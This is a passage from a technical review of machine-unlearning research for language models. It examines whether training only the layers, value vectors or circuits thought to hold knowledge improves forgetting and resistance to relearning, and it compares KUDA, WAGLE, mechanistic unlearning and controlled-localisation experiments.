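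Chen and colleagues report that, across 24 models of two sizes and excluding their own method, recovery has a rank correlation of −0.74 with FRAG and −0.10 with distance. The scores they publish for each model do not support such a large advantage for FRAG. They report FRAG correlations of −0.85 for the 1B models and −0.71 for the 3B models, but recalculating them from the published scores gives only about −0.3 for both. Rounding explains little of this difference, and the same calculation on the published distances reproduces their figures exactly (−0.36 and 0.13).

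FRAG also reveals little about methods that change many weights slightly, as Chen and colleagues concede. In all six settings, RMU scores at least as high as NPO and recovers far more. The evidence that distance is insufficient is therefore stronger than the evidence for replacing it with FRAG. A comparison at matched distances favours the pruning method of Chen and colleagues, with a rise of 0.049 compared with 0.144 for Selective Pruning, but their model had also lost more of its general ability.

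### Large activation changes that relearning reverses

The largest changes in activations may even be the least durable. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text. Unlearning mostly changed these activations along the directions in which they already varied most. Relearning then reversed these changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed the changes in low-variance directions much less.

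A simplified model of training gives a reason. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that relearning has reversed along direction k is about

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction and c is a constant. If the exponent is −3 for the leading direction, relearning has reversed 95% of the change there. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed 3%.

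This shows which changes relearning undoes, but not which of those reversals bring the knowledge back. Xiao and colleagues tested that indirectly by removing the high-variance directions from the unlearning loss. With RMU, this lowered accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions after relearning only from 54.6% to 53.9%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. With a method that also removes such directions from the gradients, it lowered accuracy from 50.5% to 43.3%. The low-variance directions seem to matter for durability, but training on them alone is not enough to make unlearning durable.

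### Predicting robustness and locating a cause

A measure can predict relearning well without showing where unlearning acts. Total distance is one number for the whole model, so it cannot identify a layer. FRAG compares each weight's change with its inputs, but it ignores their sign and whether the answer depends on the weight's output. The first-order formula requires both.

The Varga model shows that an unlearned model's distance from the original may not indicate how long relearning will take. The large change in layer 12 puts the model far from the original, but relearning can leave that change in place and only has to strengthen one head in layer 4. If unlearning had instead erased the value vector in layer 9, relearning might take much longer, although the distance could be smaller. The distance would not identify the part responsible in either case.

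Researchers could test whether the size of a change shows where unlearning acts by restoring the layers or heads that changed most, then restoring an equal number chosen at random, and comparing the recovery. Restoring a third group, chosen by gradient times change, would show whether adding direction helps. There is some reason to expect it to, since Sun and colleagues' gradient shortcut identified most of the same top heads as their full weight exchanges.

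## Training only the parts thought to hold the knowledge

Researchers who think they have located some knowledge in a model can test this by training only that region during unlearning and freezing the rest. If the region matters, this should remove the target knowledge more thoroughly, or damage other knowledge less, than training a random region of the same size.

The random region is an essential control, because training can produce forgetting from almost anywhere. Suppose unlearning may change only layer 12 of the Varga model, which plays no part in the answer. Training can still change a value vector there that fires on the prompt so that it subtracts 4 points from "Trieste", and the model answers "Vienna". The disadvantage would show up on other prompts, where the same vector might lower "Trieste" in a question about where James Joyce taught English, or might not fire on a reworded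 question about Varga. A fair comparison therefore has to cover other facts, other wordings and further training, as well as the questions used for unlearning.

Even a clear win for the chosen region would show only where a deliberate change works well, not where unrestricted unlearning acts.

### Layers chosen by causal tracing

RMU's designers chose their layers by trial and error. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, chose theirs by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that comes from the research behind the editing method ROME. It takes three runs of one model. In the first, the model reads a prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation. In the second, random noise added to the codes of the input tokens makes the model lose the answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one saved activation. The causal effect of a component is

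CE = average of (P(restored) − P(noisy))

where P is the probability of the first token of the right answer, and the average covers all prompts and token positions. If the noise lowers that probability from 80% to 10%, and restoring one MLP's output raises it to 25%, the effect at that position is 15 percentage points.

Fang and colleagues list the ten layers whose MLPs have the largest effects. Starting from the middle of the list and moving towards the output, they take the first block of four consecutive layers that includes at least three from the list. In Zephyr-7B this gives layers 6 to 9. KUDA then trains only the value vectors in those layers. On forget-set text, its loss pushes the hidden state after the last of these layers away from the state's original direction. A projection removes most of the part of each update that would change the layers' outputs on retain-set text.

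One experiment tested the choice of layers by applying the same method to other blocks. Training layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 did not remove the knowledge effectively. Training blocks within layers 4 to 9, where the MLP effects are all strong, worked well, with little difference between blocks.

This is evidence that depth matters, but it doesn't show that layers 6 to 9 store the hazardous knowledge. Fang and colleagues traced each model only once, on 1,000 general factual statements, because tracing is slow (over two hours for Zephyr, compared with about six minutes for a pass of unlearning). They found similar profiles for questions about Harry Potter and recent news, so the profile describes how the model handles facts in general and can't be used to locate knowledge of virology. Moving the block also moves the hidden state that the loss acts on, so the late blocks may have failed because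 a disturbance at layer 24 leaves too few later layers to disrupt, rather than because the weights there are unimportant.

The comparison with RMU doesn't isolate the benefit of tracing either:

| Model | WMDP biology: original | RMU | KUDA | MMLU: original | RMU | KUDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.8% | 29.2% | 29.9% | 58.1% | 56.9% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6% | 30.0% | 29.2% | 63.3% | 58.3% | 60.6% |
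| Qwen3-8B | 74.2% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 73.0% | 60.0% | 68.9% |

The two methods train overlapping layers on Zephyr and get almost the same results. KUDA does much better on Qwen, but it also uses a different loss and the projection, so the choice of layers may explain little of the improvement.

### Layers that look up facts

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that researchers should not choose which components to train only by their effect on the output. In their account, early MLPs look up a fact and add it to the residual stream at the position of the subject's name. Later components extract the fact and turn it into the next word. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to pick these later components, and unlearning there would leave the fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question could still reach it.

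They looked for the lookup layers in two ways. For athletes and their sports, they trained probes to read the sport from the hidden states and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For CounterFact, a more varied set of facts whose answers don't fall into a few classes, they used path patching. They first found the heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer's logit, and then the earlier MLPs that affect it through those components.

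In one experiment, researchers trained models to forget the sport of every basketball player while remembering the sports of other athletes. Training lowered the probability of the right answer on prompts such as "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about the same players. The methods compared included attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate of activation patching.

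| Parts trained | Forgotten athletes, trained format | Forgotten athletes, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
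| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

How the region is chosen clearly matters. After training only the components chosen by attribution patching, the model never gave the right sport in the trained format but still picked it 77% of the time in multiple choice. Training the lookup MLPs worked far better, though its advantage over training the whole model is much smaller.

Even that lead is hard to interpret, because the right answer for every forgotten athlete is "basketball", so a model could pass by learning to avoid the word. Guessing among four sports would give about 25%, so a score of 11% suggests avoidance more than ignorance. The model with all its MLPs trained, at 27.9%, comes closest to the score expected of a retrained model. The table also has no row for randomly chosen MLPs, which would show whether choosing the lookup layers matters or whether training any MLPs is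 enough.

Guo and colleagues did include random MLPs as a baseline when they edited facts instead of removing them. They edited models to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited with the other main methods. Editing the lookup layers also beat every baseline, including random MLPs, on CounterFact. Because the answers vary between facts, avoiding one word can't explain this result.

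The results on relearning are weaker. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited through causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the original answers, while models edited in the lookup layers recovered only about 20%. However, they describe editing random components, random MLPs or the whole model as competitive with editing the lookup layers on this test. The test is therefore stronger evidence against causal tracing than for the lookup layers. On CounterFact, no model recovered more than 7%, so the test couldn't distinguish the methods.

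Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by causal tracing, they could still recover almost every athlete's original sport from the early layers, while edits to the lookup layers removed much of this information. But Guo and colleagues had chosen the lookup layers for the athletes because probes became accurate there, so training those layers towards another answer was likely to disturb the probes whether or not the layers store the facts. In Gemma-2-9B, training randomly chosen MLPs did about as well on this test as training the lookup layers.

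An experiment by Guo and colleagues gives more direct evidence of where unrestricted training acts. They trained a mask that could set weights to zero but not otherwise change them, and limited it to about 6 million weights. When the mask could act anywhere in the CounterFact model, it zeroed 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads but only 0.10% of those in the lookup MLPs. This fits their claim that ordinary editing favours extraction. However, the mask zeroed only 0.12% of the weights in the extraction MLPs, hardly more than in the lookup MLPs. These percentages also don't measure how much the changes to each component affected the model.

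Guo and colleagues found that causal tracing mostly highlighted later MLPs, although it also picked out some lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B. Fang and colleagues found that it highlighted early MLPs. The two groups used different models and averaged over tokens differently, which may explain the disagreement. Training early MLPs worked well for both groups, and also in RMU and ELM. Other methods succeed without using one fixed block of early layers, such as TULIP, which chooses a layer for each token, and ALMPU, which chooses attention heads.

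### Weights chosen one at a time

A region doesn't have to be a layer. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score every weight separately. They ask how the forgetting loss would change if one weight grew by a small fraction and the model then readjusted to keep the loss on the retain set as low as possible. Their estimate, leaving out a constant factor, is

Sᵢ = θᵢ · ∂F/∂θᵢ − (1/γ) · ∂R/∂θᵢ · ∂F/∂θᵢ

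where θᵢ is the weight, F is the forgetting loss, R is the retain-set loss and γ is an estimate of how sharply R curves. Unlearning then updates the weights whose scores are largest in absolute size and freezes the rest.

The first term is again gradient times change, where the change is proportional to the weight. The second term is meant to account for the readjustment, but its derivation is questionable. If the model can readjust freely, it can shrink the enlarged weight back to its old value, which cancels the change. An exact calculation would therefore give every weight a score of 0, and the formula gives other values only because its derivation is approximate.

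WAGLE is better treated as a rule of thumb whose meaning depends on γ. For TOFU and WMDP, Jia and colleagues set γ to 0.000001, which multiplies the second term by a million. That term probably decides the ranking, so the top weights strongly affect both losses, whether the two gradients agree or conflict. For their other two tasks, removing Harry Potter text and reducing toxic answers, they set γ to 10,000 and 1,000,000, so the second term almost vanishes.

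Jia and colleagues tested WAGLE with LLaMA2-7B-chat on the task of forgetting 20 TOFU authors. These are their averages over several measures of forgetting and of remaining performance, where 1 is best:

| Method | Weights trained | Forgetting | Remaining performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO | All | 0.958 | 0.562 |
| NPO | Random selection | 0.955 | 0.423 |
| NPO | WAGLE selection | 0.960 | 0.619 |
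| Training on refusals | All | 0.723 | 0.889 |
| Training on refusals | Random selection | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| Training on refusals | WAGLE selection | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Gradient difference | All | 0.516 | 0.812 |
| Gradient difference | Random selection | 0.495 | 0.809 |
| Gradient difference | WAGLE selection | 0.535 | 0.813 |

WAGLE outperforms both alternatives throughout, but the only large difference is in remaining performance with NPO. On WMDP, it raised MMLU accuracy after NPO from 37.5% to 50.3% and lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 33.2% to 30.2%. That experiment did not compare WAGLE with random selection.

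These results provide little evidence about whether the knowledge sits in a small part of the model, because WAGLE works best when it selects between 80% and 95% of the weights. At that size, the WAGLE and random selections overlap heavily and differ mainly in which weights stay frozen. The advantage with NPO suggests that freezing the right 5% to 20% protects other abilities.

### Unlearning in a region known to hold the facts

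Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested much smaller regions. They took LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on TOFU, and trained the models to forget 20 authors by changing only 10% of their value vectors. They chose the vectors with one of three methods or at random:

- Activations ranks each value vector by the size of its coefficient on forget-set text multiplied by the vector's length.
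- MemFlex selects vectors with a large forget-set gradient that points in a different direction from the retain-set gradient.
- WAGLE, adapted to this purpose, averages its scores over the weights in each vector.

Comparing methods at a single stopping point can be unfair, because one may have gone further towards forgetting and another towards retention. Lee, Hwang and colleagues therefore blended the weights of each unlearned model with those of the original in steps of 5%, producing a series of models that ranged from no forgetting to nearly complete forgetting. They measured each model's extraction strength on both sets and calculated the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, where a larger area means a better trade-off. They also recorded the result of TOFU's statistical test at the point where general performance had fallen to 95% of its original level. This result is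 on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is ideal and more negative values are worse.

| Vectors trained with NPO | LLaMA: area | LLaMA: test | OLMo: area | OLMo: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors did best in every column, though on LLaMA their lead in area over WAGLE is tiny. The three methods may simply have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues built models in which they knew where the facts were:

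1. They fine-tuned the whole of a pretrained model on the retain set only, which gave the retrained model.
2. They picked a random 10% of its value vectors, the true region, and trained only those on the forget set. This produced the original model.
3. They picked another 10% from the remaining vectors, the random region.
4. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once changing only the true region and once changing only the random region.

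They repeated this with five random seeds and four objectives: NPO, DPO, RMU and a version of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens to which the model assigns high probability. The table shows the area under the curve.

| Objective | LLaMA: true region | LLaMA: random region | OLMo: true region | OLMo: random region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
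| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the true region brought no detectable benefit. Across both measures, the true region did better in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and every p-value was above 0.3. High p-values don't show that the regions are equal, but the measured differences were also small. On LLaMA, replacing DPO with NPO improved the area by about 0.13, while the average difference between regions was never more than 0.007.

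### Why another region can do the same work

The true region contains a perfect solution because the original model differs from the retrained model only in those vectors. Copying the old vectors back would give the retrained model exactly, with no side effects. Changing the random region could not undo the difference in the weights themselves. The experiment therefore shows that these four objectives fail to benefit from the right location, not that the facts have no location.

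Lee, Hwang and colleagues considered the related explanation that a loss on the model's answers gives too little guidance about what each vector should become. (RMU's loss works on hidden states, but it doesn't specify this either.) They therefore tried a more direct objective on LLaMA, training each layer's MLP output to match the retrained model's. Even then, the random region matched those outputs about as well as the true region did, and the curves of forgetting against retention were similar.

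Changing one value vector can cancel what another contributes, because an MLP's output is a weighted sum of many value vectors. Suppose training on the forget set made one vector add 2 points to "Trieste" per unit of its coefficient, and that coefficient is 3 on the Varga prompt, for a total of 6 points. Another vector has a coefficient of 2 on the same prompt. If unlearning makes that vector subtract 3 points per unit, the two cancel. On a prompt where only the second vector is active, "Trieste" would lose points it should keep, but changes to other vectors can compensate for that.

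With the coefficients held fixed, an exact match within one layer requires

Σ mᵢ(t) · eᵢ = −Σ mⱼ(t) · dⱼ  at every token position t

where the left-hand sum covers the random region and the right-hand sum covers the true region. Here m is a coefficient, dⱼ is what forget-set training added to value vector j, and eᵢ is the change that unlearning makes to vector i. LLaMA3.1-8B has 14,336 value vectors in each of its 32 layers, so the random region contains about 1,400 adjustable vectors per layer. If the text had fewer positions than that, an exact solution would usually exist. The 400 questions and answers in the forget set have many more, so in general the match can only be approximate. But coefficients tend to vary together, especially on text as uniform as TOFU's, which makes a close approximation easier.

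### How far the controlled test reaches

Lee, Hwang and colleagues studied only value vectors, leaving out attention and the MLP matrices that compute the coefficients, which *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* found to be better targets. They also placed the facts in the model artificially, whereas ordinary training may concentrate facts in certain layers or spread them over several kinds of component. They chose 10% because training that share worked about as well on the forget set as training the whole model.

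They used no retain data during unlearning, arguing that a developer may not have it and that it would hide the effect of the forget-set updates. Guo and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues all used retain data. If training the right region helps because forgetting and retention can be balanced better there, training without a retain loss might not show the benefit.

None of the regions produced real forgetting by the TOFU test, either. In the controlled experiment, the scores at 95% of general performance ranged from −8.6 to −14.3, so the unlearned models were still easy to distinguish from the retrained one. Perhaps a difference between the regions would appear only with a more effective method.

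### Whether the two sides conflict

Lee, Hwang and colleagues varied which vectors they trained but not which layers. Both of their regions contain about a tenth of the vectors in every layer. KUDA trains a similar share of Zephyr's value vectors, 12.5%, but these are all the value vectors in just four layers. It is quite possible that early layers are better places for unlearning than late ones, while the choice of vectors within a layer hardly matters. If so, the results on moving KUDA's block are compatible with the results on random vectors.

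The studies also differ in how they measured success. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured how well a model forgets the forget-set answers for a given loss of other knowledge, but didn't test relearning or multiple-choice versions of the questions. Guo and colleagues found the largest differences between their edited models on those tests, while the models all performed about equally well on the trained format. So on the kind of question used in both studies, the results largely agree that location makes little difference.

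WAGLE beat random selection in its designers' experiments but lost to it in those of Lee, Hwang and colleagues. The designers used it to select most of the weights in the model, including those in attention, and trained with retain data, whereas Lee, Hwang and colleagues used it to select 10% of the value vectors and trained without retain data. They acknowledge that their adaptation may not reflect the original design. Their result is good evidence against using WAGLE to find a small store of facts, but not against using it to decide which few weights to protect.

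Combining the two designs would be more informative than either study alone. A researcher could train facts into known layers, unlearn them either there or in other layers with the same number of weights, and then test the model on rephrased questions and relearning. If unlearning in the layers where the facts were trained still had no advantage, it would be hard to defend localised unlearning as a way of removing knowledge from where it is stored.

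### Circuits that move during training

Even a correct map of the original model may go out of date once training starts. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, studied this with circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. They find it by patching connections and keeping those whose effect on the output exceeds a threshold. To follow a circuit through training, they define the circuit distance as

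CD = Σ |I(before) − I(after)|

where I is the effect of patching one connection and the sum covers all connections. They divide by the largest range of effects to make tasks comparable. They also measure stability by finding the circuit from two random samples of the data and correlating the rankings of the connections.

Most of Chen, Chen and colleagues' experiments tracked ordinary fine-tuning, not unlearning. They trained Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and judging the sentiment of film reviews, and on general questions to preserve other abilities. When they trained the whole model, the circuits changed considerably, even for tasks the models already did well. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs, and attention circuits were less stable across samples. They link this to the idea that attention carries skills and MLPs carry knowledge.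 Part of the difference may come from how they count, since a layer has many attention heads but only one MLP, and dividing by the range of effects doesn't correct for the number of connections.

Chen, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training Mistral-7B: updating everything, updating only the 800 components in the task's initial circuit, and updating 800 random components with the same balance of attention and MLPs. For arithmetic, both restricted versions were more accurate than full training, but the circuit had no substantial advantage over the random selection, so the gain seems to have come from restricting training rather than from the choice of components. They suggest that the initial circuit leaves out components the model would have come to rely on during training, and that freezing these limits what it can learn.

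They also ran a smaller unlearning experiment with two tasks, the WMDP biology questions and induction. Induction is the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". The retained ability was answering elementary science questions.

| Unlearned task | Parts trained | Accuracy on the unlearned task | Accuracy on the retained task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology | Whole model | 31.5% | 46.7% |
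| WMDP biology | Random components | 28.4% | 44.1% |
| WMDP biology | Initial circuit | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Induction | Whole model | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random components | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Initial circuit | 4.5% | 36.7% |

On biology, the circuit beat the random selection by 2.0 percentage points in forgetting and 1.6 in retention. On induction, the differences were 0.3 and 0.8. Chen, Chen and colleagues take this as support for their view that localisation looks useful mainly on factual tasks, where circuits move less. With full training, the biology circuit did move less, with a distance of 0.84 in attention and 0.57 in MLPs, compared with 1.25 and 0.89 for induction. These results fit their view, but they cover only two tasks and the differences are small.

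In the controlled experiment by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, training the true region had no advantage. Moving circuits can't explain this, because the researchers placed the facts in MLPs, where circuits move least, and knew exactly which vectors had changed. A better explanation is that other vectors can compensate. Circuit movement is more likely to matter when a researcher selects whole heads or matrices, especially in attention.

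In a final test, Chen, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model without restrictions and identified the circuit it used afterward. They then started again from the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. For arithmetic, this gave clearly better results on both the new task and the old one. This suggests that the most useful region to train is the one the finished model will use, which may differ from the one the original model uses. The method isn't practical, because it requires fine-tuning the model without restrictions first.
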